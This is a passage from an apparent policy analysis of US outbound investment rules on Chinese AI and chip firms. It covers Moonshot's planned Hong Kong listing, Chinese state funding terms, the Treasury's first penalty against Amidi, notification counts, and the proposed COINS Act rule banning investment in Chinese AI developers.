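The rules can treat private and listed shares very differently. Suppose an American fund had wanted to join Moonshot's funding round at a $50 billion valuation this autumn. Training K3 almost certainly took more than 10^23 operations, so the fund would have had to report the deal, and if training took more than 10^25, the deal would have been illegal. Moonshot has confidentially applied to list in Hong Kong and hopes to do so in early 2027, according to Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* (2026). If the 2025 rule still applies then, the same fund could buy $100 million of shares in the offering without telling the Treasury.

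Buying shares in a new listing gives the company cash, whereas buying them on the exchange pays another investor. Moonshot reportedly plans to raise $3 billion to $5 billion in its listing. A cornerstone investor also lends its reputation, because the prospectus names it as a buyer. The Treasury's usual defence of the exception, that a small shareholder in a public company gives the company no help, therefore doesn't hold for new listings.

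Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls*, argued that the United States had restricted chips but not capital, and pointed to the Western banks working on the listing, which reportedly include Goldman Sachs. This is a fair description of public offerings, but the outbound investment rule has restricted private investment since January 2025. The clearest example is Zhipu, whose place on the Entity List would have barred Americans from a private deal that they would otherwise only have had to report. Yet the rule did not stop them from buying shares at Zhipu's listing.

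That does not mean many Americans bought shares. A Chinese company may choose not to offer its shares in the United States because American securities law imposes extra duties. Some institutions also avoid blacklisted companies even when the law does not require it.

American companies can also pay Moonshot without investing in it. Moonshot has been negotiating deals with Microsoft, Amazon and Google under which they would host Kimi on their cloud services and share the revenue. The rule does not normally cover commercial contracts like these.

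### Where the replacement money comes from

Foreign investors supplied roughly half of start-up funding in China in 2018. In the first eight months of 2025 they supplied a little over 10%, or $6.6 billion, according to data from Shanghai DZH published by KrASIA. Over about a decade, the proportion of funding rounds with a government-affiliated investor rose from under 5% to 16%. Because this figure counts rounds, it doesn't show how much of the money came from governments.

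Chinese AI companies get some of their money from government guidance funds. A city might put 1 billion yuan into a fund, persuade companies and banks to add 3 billion, and hire a private manager to choose the start-ups. The investor listed in the records can then look private. State-owned companies such as China Mobile also buy shares directly.

Chinese technology companies have commercial reasons to invest in AI developers. Tencent, for example, can put a developer's models into its apps and sell the developer computing services, so it may gain from a stake even if the shares do poorly. The developer gets a customer and a distributor as well as cash. American officials believed that American investors were providing these benefits, among others.

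Listings closer to home also help companies that are still private. If DeepSeek reaches the STAR Market and Moonshot reaches Hong Kong, their backers will no longer depend on a New York listing. Only so many companies can list at once, though. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (Ruberry, 2026) attributed Moonshot's interest in listing in both Hong Kong and Shanghai partly to its need for cash and partly to a long queue in Hong Kong.

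### How Chinese terms differ from dollar venture capital

An American venture fund usually accepts that most of the companies it backs will fail and return little. Many Chinese investors, particularly state-backed ones, protect themselves with a *repurchase clause*. Suppose a fund invests 100 million yuan in a start-up on condition that it goes public within five years. If it doesn't, the company, and sometimes the founder personally, must buy back the shares at the original price plus 8% annual compound interest, or about 147 million yuan.

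That makes the investment resemble a loan. The fund keeps its shares if the start-up succeeds but demands repayment if it struggles, when repaying is hardest. A founder whose savings are at risk has good reason to start selling a product quickly and to avoid research that may fail.

State investors are cautious partly because officials can get into trouble for losing public money. Local governments may also want a start-up to open an office or hire people in their city. In January 2025 the State Council told governments to judge funds on their overall results, not on individual losses, and to stop setting up funds to lure companies. It is hard to know how far local officials have followed this advice.

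But state funds can wait longer for returns than dollar venture funds. In March 2025 the head of the NDRC announced a national venture fund that would aim to attract around 1 trillion yuan and run for 20 years, about twice as long as American funds usually wait before selling their investments. Liang complained in 2023 that venture investors were wary of funding research because they eventually needed to sell their shares and wanted products soon. His complaint was about venture capital in general, so American investors might not have suited him better.

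Nothing public shows whether DeepSeek or Moonshot agreed to repurchase clauses. Both had more investors than they needed, so they could probably refuse the harshest terms. A start-up raising its first 20 million yuan has much less room to bargain.

### Comparing American and Chinese investment

Private investors put more than ten times as much money into AI in the United States as in China, according to KrASIA. In Stanford University's AI Index, the 2024 totals were $109.1 billion for the United States and $9.3 billion for China.

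The 2024 figure for China is already out of date. DeepSeek raised about $23 billion in two rounds in 2026, including Liang's own money. That is roughly two and a half times what the index recorded for the whole country in 2024. American investment has also grown quickly, so the ratio may not have changed much.

More importantly, these totals include only private funding rounds. They would leave out High-Flyer's spending on DeepSeek because no outsider bought shares, even though that money paid for models that rivalled American ones. They would also leave out a city's subsidy for electricity or a state bank's loan for a data centre. Large companies in both countries also pay for AI research and data centres out of their own revenue.

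Adding Chinese state finance to the private total would create new errors. Governments often announce a fund's fundraising target, which may be much more than it ever invests. If a national fund puts money into a city fund that then buys shares in a start-up, adding up both investments counts the same yuan twice. When China Mobile invests in DeepSeek, it is debatable whether the money is public or corporate. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of national AI strategies, notes that the English-language evidence on Chinese finance is uneven. The private totals support the claim that Americans invest far more privately, but they can't show how much less China spends on AI in total.

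### How much the change costs China

Both private companies raised well above their targets at rising valuations, which is the strongest evidence that the American rule does China little harm. This fits Weinstein's 2023 prediction. Bill Gurley, an American venture capitalist long associated with Benchmark, visited China in 2025 and said that innovation there "doesn't stop". The Next Web expected that if China started requiring approval for American money, more of the fundraising would shift to domestic investors.

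But these companies are the ones that succeeded. Total start-up funding in China has fallen since its peak in 2021, largely because dollar investment shrank, and domestic investors have not replaced all of it. American policy is only partly responsible for the decline. AI companies have probably suffered less than most, because AI was one of the state-favoured fields that attracted more money than others in 2024.

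The help that American investors provided may be harder to replace than their money, although Guo and Jiang's evidence on foreign investors ends in 2007. HSG's staff spent years inside Sequoia and kept their expertise when the firms separated. American contacts may be harder to replace than that expertise. A company that wants customers in California, for example, may find China Mobile a less useful shareholder than Benchmark.

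Political problems are more plausible for ordinary start-ups than for DeepSeek, whose founder could pay to keep control. A company with state shareholders may come under pressure to serve official priorities, and foreign governments may trust it less. So far there is little sign that either problem has slowed Moonshot. Its largest recent investors include a state-owned phone company, and American cloud companies still want to host its model.

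Losing American investors appears to have done little harm to established Chinese developers. It could hurt new companies more, because American investors concentrated on early rounds, when a start-up has few alternatives. A fall in the number of first rounds for Chinese AI start-ups, relative to start-ups in industries that the rule does not cover, would suggest such harm. Weinstein and Luong's count of deals could have been a starting point for this comparison, but it stops in 2021.

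## The first fine and what notifications tell the government

Weinstein and Luong had to count American investments from a commercial database because the government kept no count. Since January 2025 the government has had one source of its own, the notices that investors must file with the Treasury. The notices are useful only if investors file them, and on 7 October 2026 the Treasury announced its first penalty against a company that had not filed.

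The Treasury issued its first fine under the Outbound Investment Security Program, for $200,000, to Amidi, LLC, the parent of the American start-up investor Plug and Play Tech Center. Newsroom America carried the announcement as *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026). On 19 April 2025, a Chinese fund that Amidi controls put about $92,478 into Shanghai Qiongche Intelligent Technology, a private company better known as Noematrix, and Amidi did not report the deal. The Treasury fined Amidi in July 2026 but did not announce the fine until October, according to *中美角力丨美財政部首對美企投資中國敏感技術開罰單* (2026) in the Hong Kong business newspaper 信報.

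### Why the deal was legal but reportable

A Chinese fund bought a stake in a Chinese company. The 2025 rule still applied because Amidi controlled the fund and therefore had to report its notifiable deals.

Noematrix works on *embodied AI*, models and software that help robots understand their surroundings and carry out physical tasks. *美國財政部開首筆對中AI投資罰單 投資人未申報遭罹* (方, 2026), a Taiwanese article that draws on the South China Morning Post, reports that the company's technology has uses in logistics, housework and food processing. None of these uses is military, but the 2025 rule lists the control of robots as a notifiable use regardless of what the robots do. An investor therefore has to file a notice for a company that trains a small model to control food-packing robots, but usually not for one that trains a chatbot of the same size.

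Linklaters' *Final US Regulations on Outbound Foreign Investment* summarised the draft rule as prohibiting investment in exclusively military AI, requiring notice for AI with both civilian and security uses, and leaving purely civilian AI alone. That summary describes the general approach fairly, but an investor who relied on it might have wrongly assumed that a food-processing robot was exempt.

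The deal would have been illegal if Noematrix had met any of the rule's criteria for a ban, for example by designing its systems for military use. The Treasury has not published its analysis, but it penalised Amidi only for failing to report, so it presumably found that none of the criteria applied. Amidi could have kept the shares and still complied by filing a notice by 19 May 2025.

### How the Treasury found the deal

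The Treasury attributed the discovery to its "regular and ongoing compliance and market monitoring efforts" and gave no details. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Enforcement Overview and Guidance* (2025) lists the department's general sources as other government agencies, public information, tips and the investors who file notices. Officials expected searches of commercial databases to add little cost, because the department already subscribed to some.

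Notices from other investors may be especially useful. A notice has to identify the relevant parties to a deal and include a chart of the company's structure afterwards. If two American funds join the same round and only one files, the government could discover the other's investment from that notice.

The Treasury began asking questions soon after the rule took effect. Cooley's *US Outbound Investment Enforcement Is Now Live* reported in May 2025 that officials were already pursuing possible violations, and Torres Trade Law's *Outbound Enforcement Has Started* described several reports of officials contacting venture capital and private equity firms. David Holley of the consultancy StoneTurn told Foreign Investment Watch that, as he understood it, officials wanted to know how investors had decided a deal was permissible. The letter to Benchmark about Manus fits this pattern. Officials can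 also subpoena documents and require answers under oath.

The Amidi case shows that the Treasury can find a very small deal, but not how many others it misses. A single announced penalty in 21 months could mean that violations are rare or that most go undetected. The Treasury may also have dealt with other cases quietly, since its guidance says that a violation won't necessarily lead to a penalty.

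### Why $200,000?

The maximum penalty was the rule's fixed sum, because that is higher than twice the value of Amidi's investment ($184,956). PolicyRisk's *Treasury Inflates Fines for Shady Tech Investments in Risky Nations* (2025) reports that the fixed sum rose to $377,700 in January 2025. If the Treasury used that figure, it fined Amidi only a little over half of the maximum, though the fine was still more than twice what Amidi had invested.

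The Treasury did not explain how it reached this number, as 方 noted. Its guidance lists factors that can raise or lower a penalty, including harm to national security, whether the violation was careless or deliberate, how senior the people involved were, and how well the company cooperated. It lists them in alphabetical order and gives no formula for combining them.

The guidance says that a penalised company should receive a summary of the facts and of how it broke the rule. The public announcement contains much less. It doesn't disclose whether Amidi knew that it had to file, which is probably what other investors most want to know, so they can't tell whether the $200,000 penalty was for an honest mistake or something worse. It also doesn't mention any self-disclosure by Amidi, which seems unlikely because the Treasury says it found the deal through its own monitoring.

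The size of the fine matters because filing is expensive relative to a small investment. The U.S. Treasury Department estimated in 2024 that preparing a notice would take 50 hours at $221 to $290 an hour, for a total of $11,050 to $14,500. The higher figure is about 16% of what Amidi's fund invested. At that cost, an investor who cared only about money and expected a $200,000 fine if caught would save by not filing as long as the chance of being caught was below about 7%.

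This calculation leaves out legal fees and damage to the investor's reputation, so the real incentive to file is stronger. The incentive also grows with the size of the deal, because the maximum fine rises while the notice costs about the same to prepare. Investors have the least reason to file for small early investments, and most American deals in Chinese AI before the rule were early-stage.

### What a notice contains

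A notice is due within 30 days of closing, and the chief executive or an authorised colleague has to certify that it is accurate and complete. Besides the price, the investor's stake and the company's managers, listed activities and known users, it covers the following:

- **The investor:** its ultimate owner and the structure of its corporate group.
- **The deal:** the closing date, how the investor calculated the value, and the form of payment.
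- **The company:** its owner and corporate structure, and the reason it counts as a covered foreign person.
- **A late discovery:** if the investor learned only after closing that the rule covered the deal, what it learned and when, why it hadn't known earlier, and what checks it had made.

If the investor can't obtain some of this information, it must explain why and describe how it tried. If the missing information later turns up, the investor has 30 days to pass it on.

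The most revealing parts of a notification about an AI company are those describing its activities and users. Suppose an American fund buys shares in a start-up that trained a general-purpose model with 5 × 10^23 operations. The fund must report that the company develops a system above the 10^23 threshold, and must name any police force it knows to be a customer. Officials also learn who runs the company.

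Officials don't necessarily learn how large the models are, because the rule doesn't require an estimate of training compute. It also doesn't require investors to report how many chips the company has, where they are, what data it trains on, how well its models perform or how it tests them for dangerous abilities. The rule is more specific about chip companies, and investors in them sometimes have to state the generation of manufacturing technology.

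Officials can ask for more, including the pitch decks and other documents investors must keep. A pitch deck for a new model might well describe the planned cluster, the training budget and the intended customers. The Treasury has not disclosed how often it asks for these documents.

### When the information arrives

By the time the Treasury reads a notice, the company usually has the money, although an investor may file before closing.

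The notice can still arrive before the AI work that the investment pays for. For example, a start-up might close a funding round in January, rent a cluster in March and finish training a model in August. An American investor would have to file by about the end of February, so officials could learn of the plan about six months before the model existed. But the investor does not have to report later changes in the company's plans. If the start-up decided in April to train a much larger model, officials might not learn of this until an American joined its next round.

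A more basic limit is that the program produces the least information about the AI companies that worry the government most, because Americans have to report the less sensitive deals and may not make the most sensitive ones. If everybody obeys the rule, no American invests privately in a Chinese company that has trained a model with more than 10^25 operations, and the Treasury receives no notices of new investments in it, except from investors who discover after closing that their deal would have been prohibited.

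### About 100 notices in 21 months

The U.S. Treasury reported in October 2026 that it had received about 100 notices in roughly 21 months. They came from venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks, individual investors and entrepreneurs. All of them concerned chip and AI companies, the only types of company for which the 2025 rule has a notifiable category.

That is well below the Treasury's forecast. When it wrote the rule, the Treasury searched PitchBook, another commercial database of company funding, for American investments in Chinese chip, AI and quantum companies. It found about 318 investments by 180 investors between roughly 2021 and 2023, or 106 a year. It treated this as a lower bound because the database misses deals.

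In its draft rule, the Treasury doubled PitchBook's annual figure to allow for missing deals. One commenter thought the rule would cost at least ten times as much as the Treasury had estimated. The Treasury rejected that estimate but tripled the PitchBook figure in the final rule, to 318 deals a year, although it had no better data. To get a maximum cost, it assumed that all of these deals would require a notice.

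| | Per year | Over 21 months |
|---|---|---|
| Investments in PitchBook, 2021–2023 | 106 | 186 |
| Treasury's high forecast | 318 | 557 |
| Notices received | 57 | 100 |

The Treasury has therefore received about half as many notices as the PitchBook figure implies, and less than a fifth of its high forecast. The comparison is rough, partly because two American investors in the same funding round each file a notice, and an investor in a convertible loan may file twice, so the 100 notices could represent noticeably fewer than 100 investments.

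American investment in China had already fallen sharply before the rule took effect, and the forecast relied on data going back to 2021, when Chinese start-up funding peaked. The rule itself also stopped some deals. A commenter predicted that investors would abandon legal investments because of the cost or perceived risk. The Treasury expected this in only a very small number of cases, reasoning that investors would accept the extra work for an investment that was clearly better than the alternatives.

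Many deals also fall outside the notification requirement. PitchBook's category of AI companies is much broader than the rule's definition. It could include a company that sells shopping recommendations based on a small model, and an investor in that company would have nothing to report. Other deals in the forecast would have been prohibited, so investors who complied with the rule would not have made them or filed notices.

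Some investors have broken the rule, as Amidi did. The U.S. Treasury wrote that it had been watching unreported or potentially prohibited investments, but it did not say how many.

The gap alone is poor evidence of widespread violations. Suppose that American investment has fallen by half since 2021–2023 and that half of the remaining deals are notifiable. If PitchBook's count was complete, the Treasury should have received about 46 notices, less than half the number it did receive. Under the high forecast, it should have received about 139, so more than a quarter would be missing. Both assumptions are made up, but other reasonable ones would not settle whether violations are widespread either.

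The Treasury could get a better answer by looking up recent deals in PitchBook and similar sources, checking which American investors had filed notices, and asking the others why they had not. Its letters to investors suggest that it does something like this. Outsiders can't do the same because the notices are confidential.

### Staff, money and published data

The Office of Global Transactions, a new office within the Treasury's Office of Investment Security, runs the program, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *Treasury Department Issues Final Rule Creating U.S. Outbound Investment Security Program* (2024). The Treasury expected to spend $4 million to $8 million to set up computer systems and $2 million to $3 million to maintain them. It estimated staff costs at less than $2 million for the 2024 fiscal year, before the rule took effect, and had no estimate for enforcement costs.

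The COINS Act has since authorised a much larger budget of $150 million a year for fiscal years 2026 and 2027, according to Arnold & Porter's *National Defense Authorization Act Introduces New Outbound Investment Regime* (2025). It also lets the Treasury hire faster than usual. Congress has to provide the money itself through a separate law, so the program may have received far less. The number of people working on it does not appear to be public.

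If the program did receive $150 million, processing 57 notices a year would use very little of it. Most of the money could go to finding unreported deals and studying Chinese companies. That would suit the program, since the Treasury found the first known violation through its own monitoring.

The Treasury said in 2024 that notices would help it identify investment trends and improve the rule, and it kept the right to publish anonymised data. One commenter wanted a monthly breakdown by place and industry for the intelligence agencies. Officials pointed instead to a program assessment they must send to the president, which may include such data.

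The public has so far seen little beyond the approximate number of notices and the types of investor. The Treasury has not published how much money the notices cover, how many concern AI, or how many investors filed because of robots and how many because of training compute. It could publish these figures without identifying anyone. Reed Smith's *Outbound investment rules expanded* lists annual reports to Congress among the Treasury's new duties under the COINS Act, and those reports could include the figures.

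## The COINS Act and the rule proposed in October 2026

The COINS Act requires the Treasury to report to Congress, and it put into statute a program that had been based on a president's emergency order. To carry out the Act, the Treasury has proposed replacing the 2025 rule with a new regulation, Part 851. The 2025 rule, which is still in force, bans private investment in Chinese companies that train very large models or build AI for military or surveillance use. Part 851 would extend this ban to Chinese companies that develop AI of any kind.

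### Earlier bills

Members of Congress have tried to restrict outbound investment since 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service. An attempt in 2018 failed. In July 2023, the Senate voted 91 to 6 to add a reporting requirement to the annual defence bill, but negotiators from the two chambers left it out of the final text. Some House Republicans wanted to sanction named Chinese companies instead of regulating whole industries. A government funding bill in December 2024 included broader investment restrictions, but Republican leaders removed them, along with other parts of the bill, after Donald Trump and Elon Musk attacked it.

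By 2025 the Treasury had a working program, so Congress only had to decide whether to keep it and in what form. Rhodium Group credits the House Select Committee, which had investigated Sequoia and GGV, with initiating the COINS Act. Congress attached the Act to the defence bill for fiscal year 2026. It gives both camps some of what they wanted by regulating whole technologies and restricting the securities of blacklisted companies.

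### What the Act changed

The Act adds a new title to the Defense Production Act of 1950, which also contains the statute behind CFIUS. The outbound program therefore no longer depends on an emergency declaration that the president has to renew every year, but it will lapse after seven years unless Congress renews it.

The Act adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela to the countries of concern. Egan and colleagues expected this to make little difference, because sanctions and other laws already restrict American investment there. After the United States captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, the law firm Sidley (2026) questioned whether Venezuela would stay on the list. The proposed rule leaves it out and covers China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, according to the law firm Wiley's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech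 and AI Prohibitions* (2026).

Russia could matter more than the lawyers expected. Wiseman and Tang pointed out that the proposal appeared days after President Trump waived sanctions on Russia following a diesel deal with Vladimir Putin. If the United States keeps loosening those sanctions, the outbound rule could become a real limit on American investment in Russian technology.

The Act also extends the program from three areas of technology to five, adding high-performance computing and hypersonic systems, which travel at five or more times the speed of sound. According to the Treasury's announcement of the proposal, carried by Newsroom America as *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026), the Treasury secretary can set technical parameters for each area and can add others after consulting congressional committees and inviting public comment. Secretary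 Scott Bessent has used that power to propose adding biotechnology.

Investors may benefit most from the Act's new procedure for advisory opinions, which lets them ask whether they have classified a deal correctly. The law firm Covington (2025) notes that the Treasury can publish anonymised opinions, so investors could gradually learn how officials read the rule. They could not learn this from the sparse announcement of the Amidi fine. But the Treasury describes its answers as "non-binding feedback", so an investor who gets a favourable one can't be sure that officials will stick to it. Officials would also learn about some deals from the requests before those deals close.

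### The ban on AI investments

WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) describes the central change, which would bar Americans from investing in a covered foreign person that develops any "super intelligence system", or SI system. This is the Trump administration's name for AI, and it is confusing because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, while the proposed rule would apply the term to ordinary products. According to Rhodium Group, the definition includes anything that runs on a model, such as agent software, industrial robots, self-driving vehicles and drones.

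The 2025 rule already defines AI systems broadly enough to include software that runs on a model, but it then excludes most products through tests based on the system's purpose and the compute used to train it. The proposed rule would remove both tests. An American can currently buy shares in the maker of a translation app built on a small model without telling anyone, but the proposal would make that purchase illegal. Amidi's investment in Noematrix would also have been illegal, even with a notice.

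Rhodium Group attributes the decision to drop the compute thresholds to AI advancing too fast for any single benchmark to identify the advanced models. DeepSeek's V3 is good evidence for this, because its main training run stayed under the threshold for a ban.

But this is a reason to stop relying on compute, and it doesn't explain why the Treasury should ban investment in a translation app. The Treasury could have dropped the thresholds and required a notice for every deal involving AI with no military or surveillance use. Investors also wouldn't have had to estimate compute, and officials would have learned much more about who was investing in Chinese AI.

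The proposal would eliminate the notifiable category for AI, because every investment in a Chinese AI developer would be either banned or exempt. The government would therefore learn less about these investments. It would receive new notices about AI developers only when investors discovered after closing that a deal was prohibited, if the Treasury keeps the requirement to report such deals, or when the company also did notifiable work on chips.

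### A customer-service start-up under both rules

Suppose a fifteen-person company in Chengdu takes an open model, trains it further on a retailer's past conversations with shoppers, and sells the result as a customer-service chatbot. The company has no military or police customers and doesn't want any. A fund in California wants to buy a tenth of it for $2 million.

Under the 2025 rule, which is still in force, the answer depends mostly on which model the company started from, because the original model's training compute counts towards the total. If the original had 1 billion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, its training took about 6 × 10^22 operations, which is below both thresholds. If the company started from Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B instead, the total would be about 7 × 10^23 operations and the fund would have to file a notice.

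| What the start-up does | 2025 rule (in force) | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Builds a chatbot around a model without changing it | Not covered | Probably prohibited |
| Substantially modifies a model trained with 6 × 10^22 operations | Not covered | Prohibited |
| Substantially modifies Qwen3-30B-A3B | Notifiable | Prohibited |
| Substantially modifies a model trained with more than 10^25 operations | Prohibited | Prohibited |

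The first row is the least certain. The 2025 rule doesn't count merely connecting a product to a model as development. Under the proposed definition, though, the chatbot software the start-up wrote would itself be an SI system. The U.S. Treasury says the proposal keeps some definitions from the 2025 rule, so a narrow reading of "develop" could still allow the deal, but the "wrapper" argument that Benchmark's lawyers made about Manus would be much harder to win.

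The proposed rule would not be retroactive. If the fund had bought its shares in 2025, it could keep them, but it might not be able to buy more, because the 2025 rule treats each funding round as a new transaction and the new rule may do the same. If the start-up then issued new shares amounting to a fifth of the enlarged company and the fund could not buy any, its stake would fall from 10% to 8%.

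### Which companies would count as Chinese

Covington expected a test of who directs a company to be one of the most important practical changes. The 2025 rule already counts a company as Chinese if the Chinese government has the power to direct its management. Rhodium Group reports that the proposal extends this to companies under the "control or direction" of any Chinese entity, citizen or permanent resident, whether through shares, a contract or some other means.

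For example, a Chinese citizen might hold 30% of the shares and votes in a Singapore start-up while Americans and Europeans hold the rest. The start-up would not be Chinese under the ownership test in the 2025 rule. But if a shareholders' agreement lets him appoint the chief executive and approve the budget, the start-up would probably count as Chinese under the proposed test, and an investor would have to read the agreement to find out.

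The Treasury may have had another reason to include ordinary citizens. Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025) sets out the Act's definition of a covered foreign person. The ownership clause counts shares held by a country of concern, its government, its companies and its political leaders, including members of the Communist Party's Central Committee, but doesn't mention ordinary citizens. Read literally, it could leave out a Singapore company whose founders are Chinese citizens and own most of the shares. The proposed control test would cover most of these companies, because majority owners can usually direct the management.

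However, the Act's control clause covers companies under the direction or control of a country of concern or its government, companies or political leaders, and doesn't mention ordinary citizens either. A critic could therefore argue that the Treasury has gone further than Congress did.

The proposal also broadens the definition of *principal place of business*. Under the 2025 rule, this is mainly the place from which managers direct the company. According to Rhodium Group, the new definition would include the place where the company does most of its business, regardless of its official headquarters. A drug developer registered in the Cayman Islands and run from Singapore would count as Chinese if its laboratories and staff were mostly in Shanghai.

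The change is probably a response to Manus, and it might well have settled the company's status when Benchmark invested. By December 2025, Manus had closed its Chinese offices, so the same test would have pointed to Singapore, and officials would have had to show that Chinese citizens still directed the company.

The Act is narrower than the 2025 rule in a few cases. It drops the test based on how much of a company's revenue, profit or spending comes from Chinese businesses. Egan and colleagues doubted that this would matter much. Some companies that meet that test may still be covered by the broader definition of principal place of business.

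The Act also covers only non-American companies, as a comparison by the law firm Clifford Chance (2025) shows. Under that wording, a California start-up whose majority owner is a Chinese citizen on a temporary visa would no longer count as Chinese.

### American executives at foreign companies

The proposed rule would require Americans who work for foreign investors to report personally to the Treasury any notifiable deal they knowingly directed, according to Rhodium Group. Under the 2025 rule, an American on the investment committee of a Hong Kong fund can vote for such a deal without reporting it to anyone.

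Suppose the fund buys shares in a Chinese company that packages older chips. No American money funds the deal and no American controls the fund, yet its American committee member would have to describe the deal to the American government. Her employer may object, and she may have promised to keep its business confidential. She could recuse herself, but she would then be less useful to the fund. Rhodium expects the provision to complicate recusals, and sees a risk that foreign companies will start to see their American executives as liabilities.

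The Treasury would receive notices of some deals it does not learn about today. It would receive none about AI developers, because Americans would be prohibited from taking part in investments in them.

### Small deals and listed shares

Reports differ on whether the proposal's $50,000 threshold would limit the whole rule or only the duty to file a notice. Wiseman and Tang wrote that the rule would apply only to investments above that amount. On the other reading, a $40,000 investment in the Chengdu start-up would still be illegal. The Act favours Wiseman and Tang's reading. Reed Smith explains that it lists deals below a value set by the Treasury among the *excepted transactions*. Under the 2025 rule, excepted transactions are exempt from both the ban and the duty to file a notice. The threshold would not have helped Amidi, whose fund invested about $92,000.

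An exception for small investments saves a lot of paperwork, but it fits less well with the concern about what investors provide besides money. A famous Silicon Valley investor who puts $40,000 into a startup's first round may attract more attention and introduce the company to more people than a bank that later invests $5 million.

Reed Smith also lists a new exception for whole categories of deals that the Treasury secretary considers in the national interest. The 2025 rule allows such exemptions only deal by deal. With the new power, a secretary could narrow the AI ban without rewriting it, for example by exempting medical software.

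The proposal would still exclude many purchases of publicly traded stock, so the rules for private and listed companies would differ more than they do now. Americans could not invest $60,000 in a private company that makes customer-service chatbots, but they could probably buy $100 million of shares in Moonshot once it lists. This is an odd result if officials are worried about the most capable Chinese developers, since those are the companies most able to go public.

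### Chips and supercomputers

The proposed changes for chips are more selective, and the Treasury would keep a notifiable category. Rhodium Group lists the main additions to the ban:

- inputs for deep ultraviolet lithography, the older method of printing chips that Chinese factories still depend on
- high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to an AI processor and feeds it data
- chips hardened against radiation, which satellites and some weapons need
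- optical parts that carry data between the chips in an AI data centre as light

The ban would also cover more companies that work with compound semiconductors, such as gallium nitride and silicon carbide, which are useful in radar and power electronics. The 2025 rule covers the manufacture of some of these chips, and the proposal would add their development.

Investors would have to report deals with companies that design or make any other chip, including companies that only assemble and test chips. They would also have to report deals with makers of testing equipment, packaging equipment and equipment for older generations of chips. The 2025 rule already restricts some investments in supercomputing, and investors would now also have to report investments in the connections that link processors into one machine.

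A notifiable deal would become prohibited if the Chinese company, or one of its affiliates or subsidiaries, appeared on certain lists. The Entity List already has this effect. The proposal would add the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies (the 1260H list) and a forthcoming list of biotechnology companies of concern. Because the proposal would ban most AI and biotechnology deals anyway, the lists would mainly affect chip deals.

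The 1260H list could make a large difference there. In January 2025 the Pentagon added Tencent and the battery maker CATL, both of which later invested in DeepSeek. Americans would be banned from investing in a Tencent-owned maker of simple chips for as long as Tencent stayed on the list. If Tencent owned only a tenth of the chipmaker, whether the ban applied would depend on what counts as an affiliate.

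### Biotechnology

The proposal would ban investment across much of the biotechnology industry, mostly without technical limits. It covers companies that use biological systems to make medicines, including vaccines, antibodies and gene therapies. According to WilmerHale, it also covers dangerous agents and toxins, biofuels, explosives, self-repairing materials, brain-computer interfaces and some manufacturing equipment. Rhodium Group had expected the Treasury to begin by requiring notices for biotechnology, and to ban investment in a few military niches at most.

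*Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* quotes the Treasury's reasons, which are biological weapons, brain-computer interfaces, the security of American supply chains, and China's efforts to make its own militarily useful technology. The concern about biological weapons clearly supports a ban on investing in companies that work with dangerous pathogens, but it is harder to see how it applies to a company that makes biofuel. For ordinary medicines, the Treasury relies mainly on the supply-chain argument, which is about economic dependence more than weapons.

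The drug industry also shows how foreign competitors could benefit. Rhodium Group reports that the Treasury is concerned that American drug companies could lose access to Chinese research while European ones keep it. The 2025 rule does not cover ordinary licensing contracts. If the new rule doesn't either, an American company could still buy the rights to a Chinese drug, but not a share of the company that discovered it.

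### The debate over breadth

Lawyers and analysts disagree about how much the proposed rule would change. The Wiley alert calls the changes to the covered technologies and countries modest, while WilmerHale calls the proposal a major expansion and Rhodium describes its prohibitions as uncharacteristically broad for the current administration. Wiley's description is reasonable for the program's structure, since investors would still classify their own deals and either report them or forgo them, but the changes for AI and biotechnology are hard to call modest.

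Craig Singleton, a supporter of the proposal who likened the effect of capital to that of technology transfer, told Wiseman and Tang that it signals to markets that Washington is watching where American money goes and what it helps to build. Bessent said the proposal would prevent adversaries from using American investment to develop technologies that threaten national security.

The case of 4Paradigm supports a ban on the whole sector better than either of these statements does. The company won its army contract years after Sequoia's China arm first invested, but a rule against investing in any AI developer would have applied from the start.

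The case also shows that such a ban might achieve little, since most of Sequoia China's investment was in yuan and 4Paradigm might easily have replaced the dollars. A very small start-up would find American money harder to replace, but most small start-ups never work for an army, and the proposed rule would treat them the same as those that do.

Investors' lawyers have focused on the compliance burden. Jason Chipman of WilmerHale told Wiseman and Tang that the rule "will require more substantial compliance programs to manage risk". The firm expects heavier obligations for funds and financial institutions with business in China.

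Bessent responds that the proposal gives investors clarity. For AI this is partly true, because a fund would no longer have to estimate training compute or guess what a founder intends. It would only have to determine whether the company develops AI, which a Chinese software start-up in 2026 usually will. The control test would make the rule less clear, since an investor in Singapore or London would have to find out who really directs a company. For companies that are plainly Chinese, the investments that Americans have to give up would matter much more than the hours spent on paperwork.

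Congress authorised the Treasury to set technical parameters for prohibited and notifiable AI, and opponents could also argue that a ban on "any" system sets none. The Treasury could reply that the law permits parameters without requiring them, or that the definition of an SI system is itself a parameter. A court might accept either reply, but the objection gives the Treasury a reason to explain in the final rule why a narrower ban would not work.

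China's Ministry of Commerce responded two days after the proposal came out. According to Xinhua's *China voices firm opposition to U.S. proposal to expand outbound investment curbs* (2026), a spokesperson called it discriminatory and accused the United States of overstretching the concept of national security. The ministry said that the rules would hurt American companies and went against an understanding between the two presidents. It reserved the right to take "corresponding measures" but did not name any. In China Daily's *Proposed US investment curbs slammed* (2026), business leaders said that the restrictions would benefit neither side and would not make China less attractive to investors.

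The complaint about national security is fair for chatbots and biofuel, and American investors could make it too. But China is in a weak position to make it after cancelling the sale of Manus on national security grounds. The claim that the rules would hurt China little also weakens Beijing's argument against them, although it supports the American critics who think the ban would do more harm than good.

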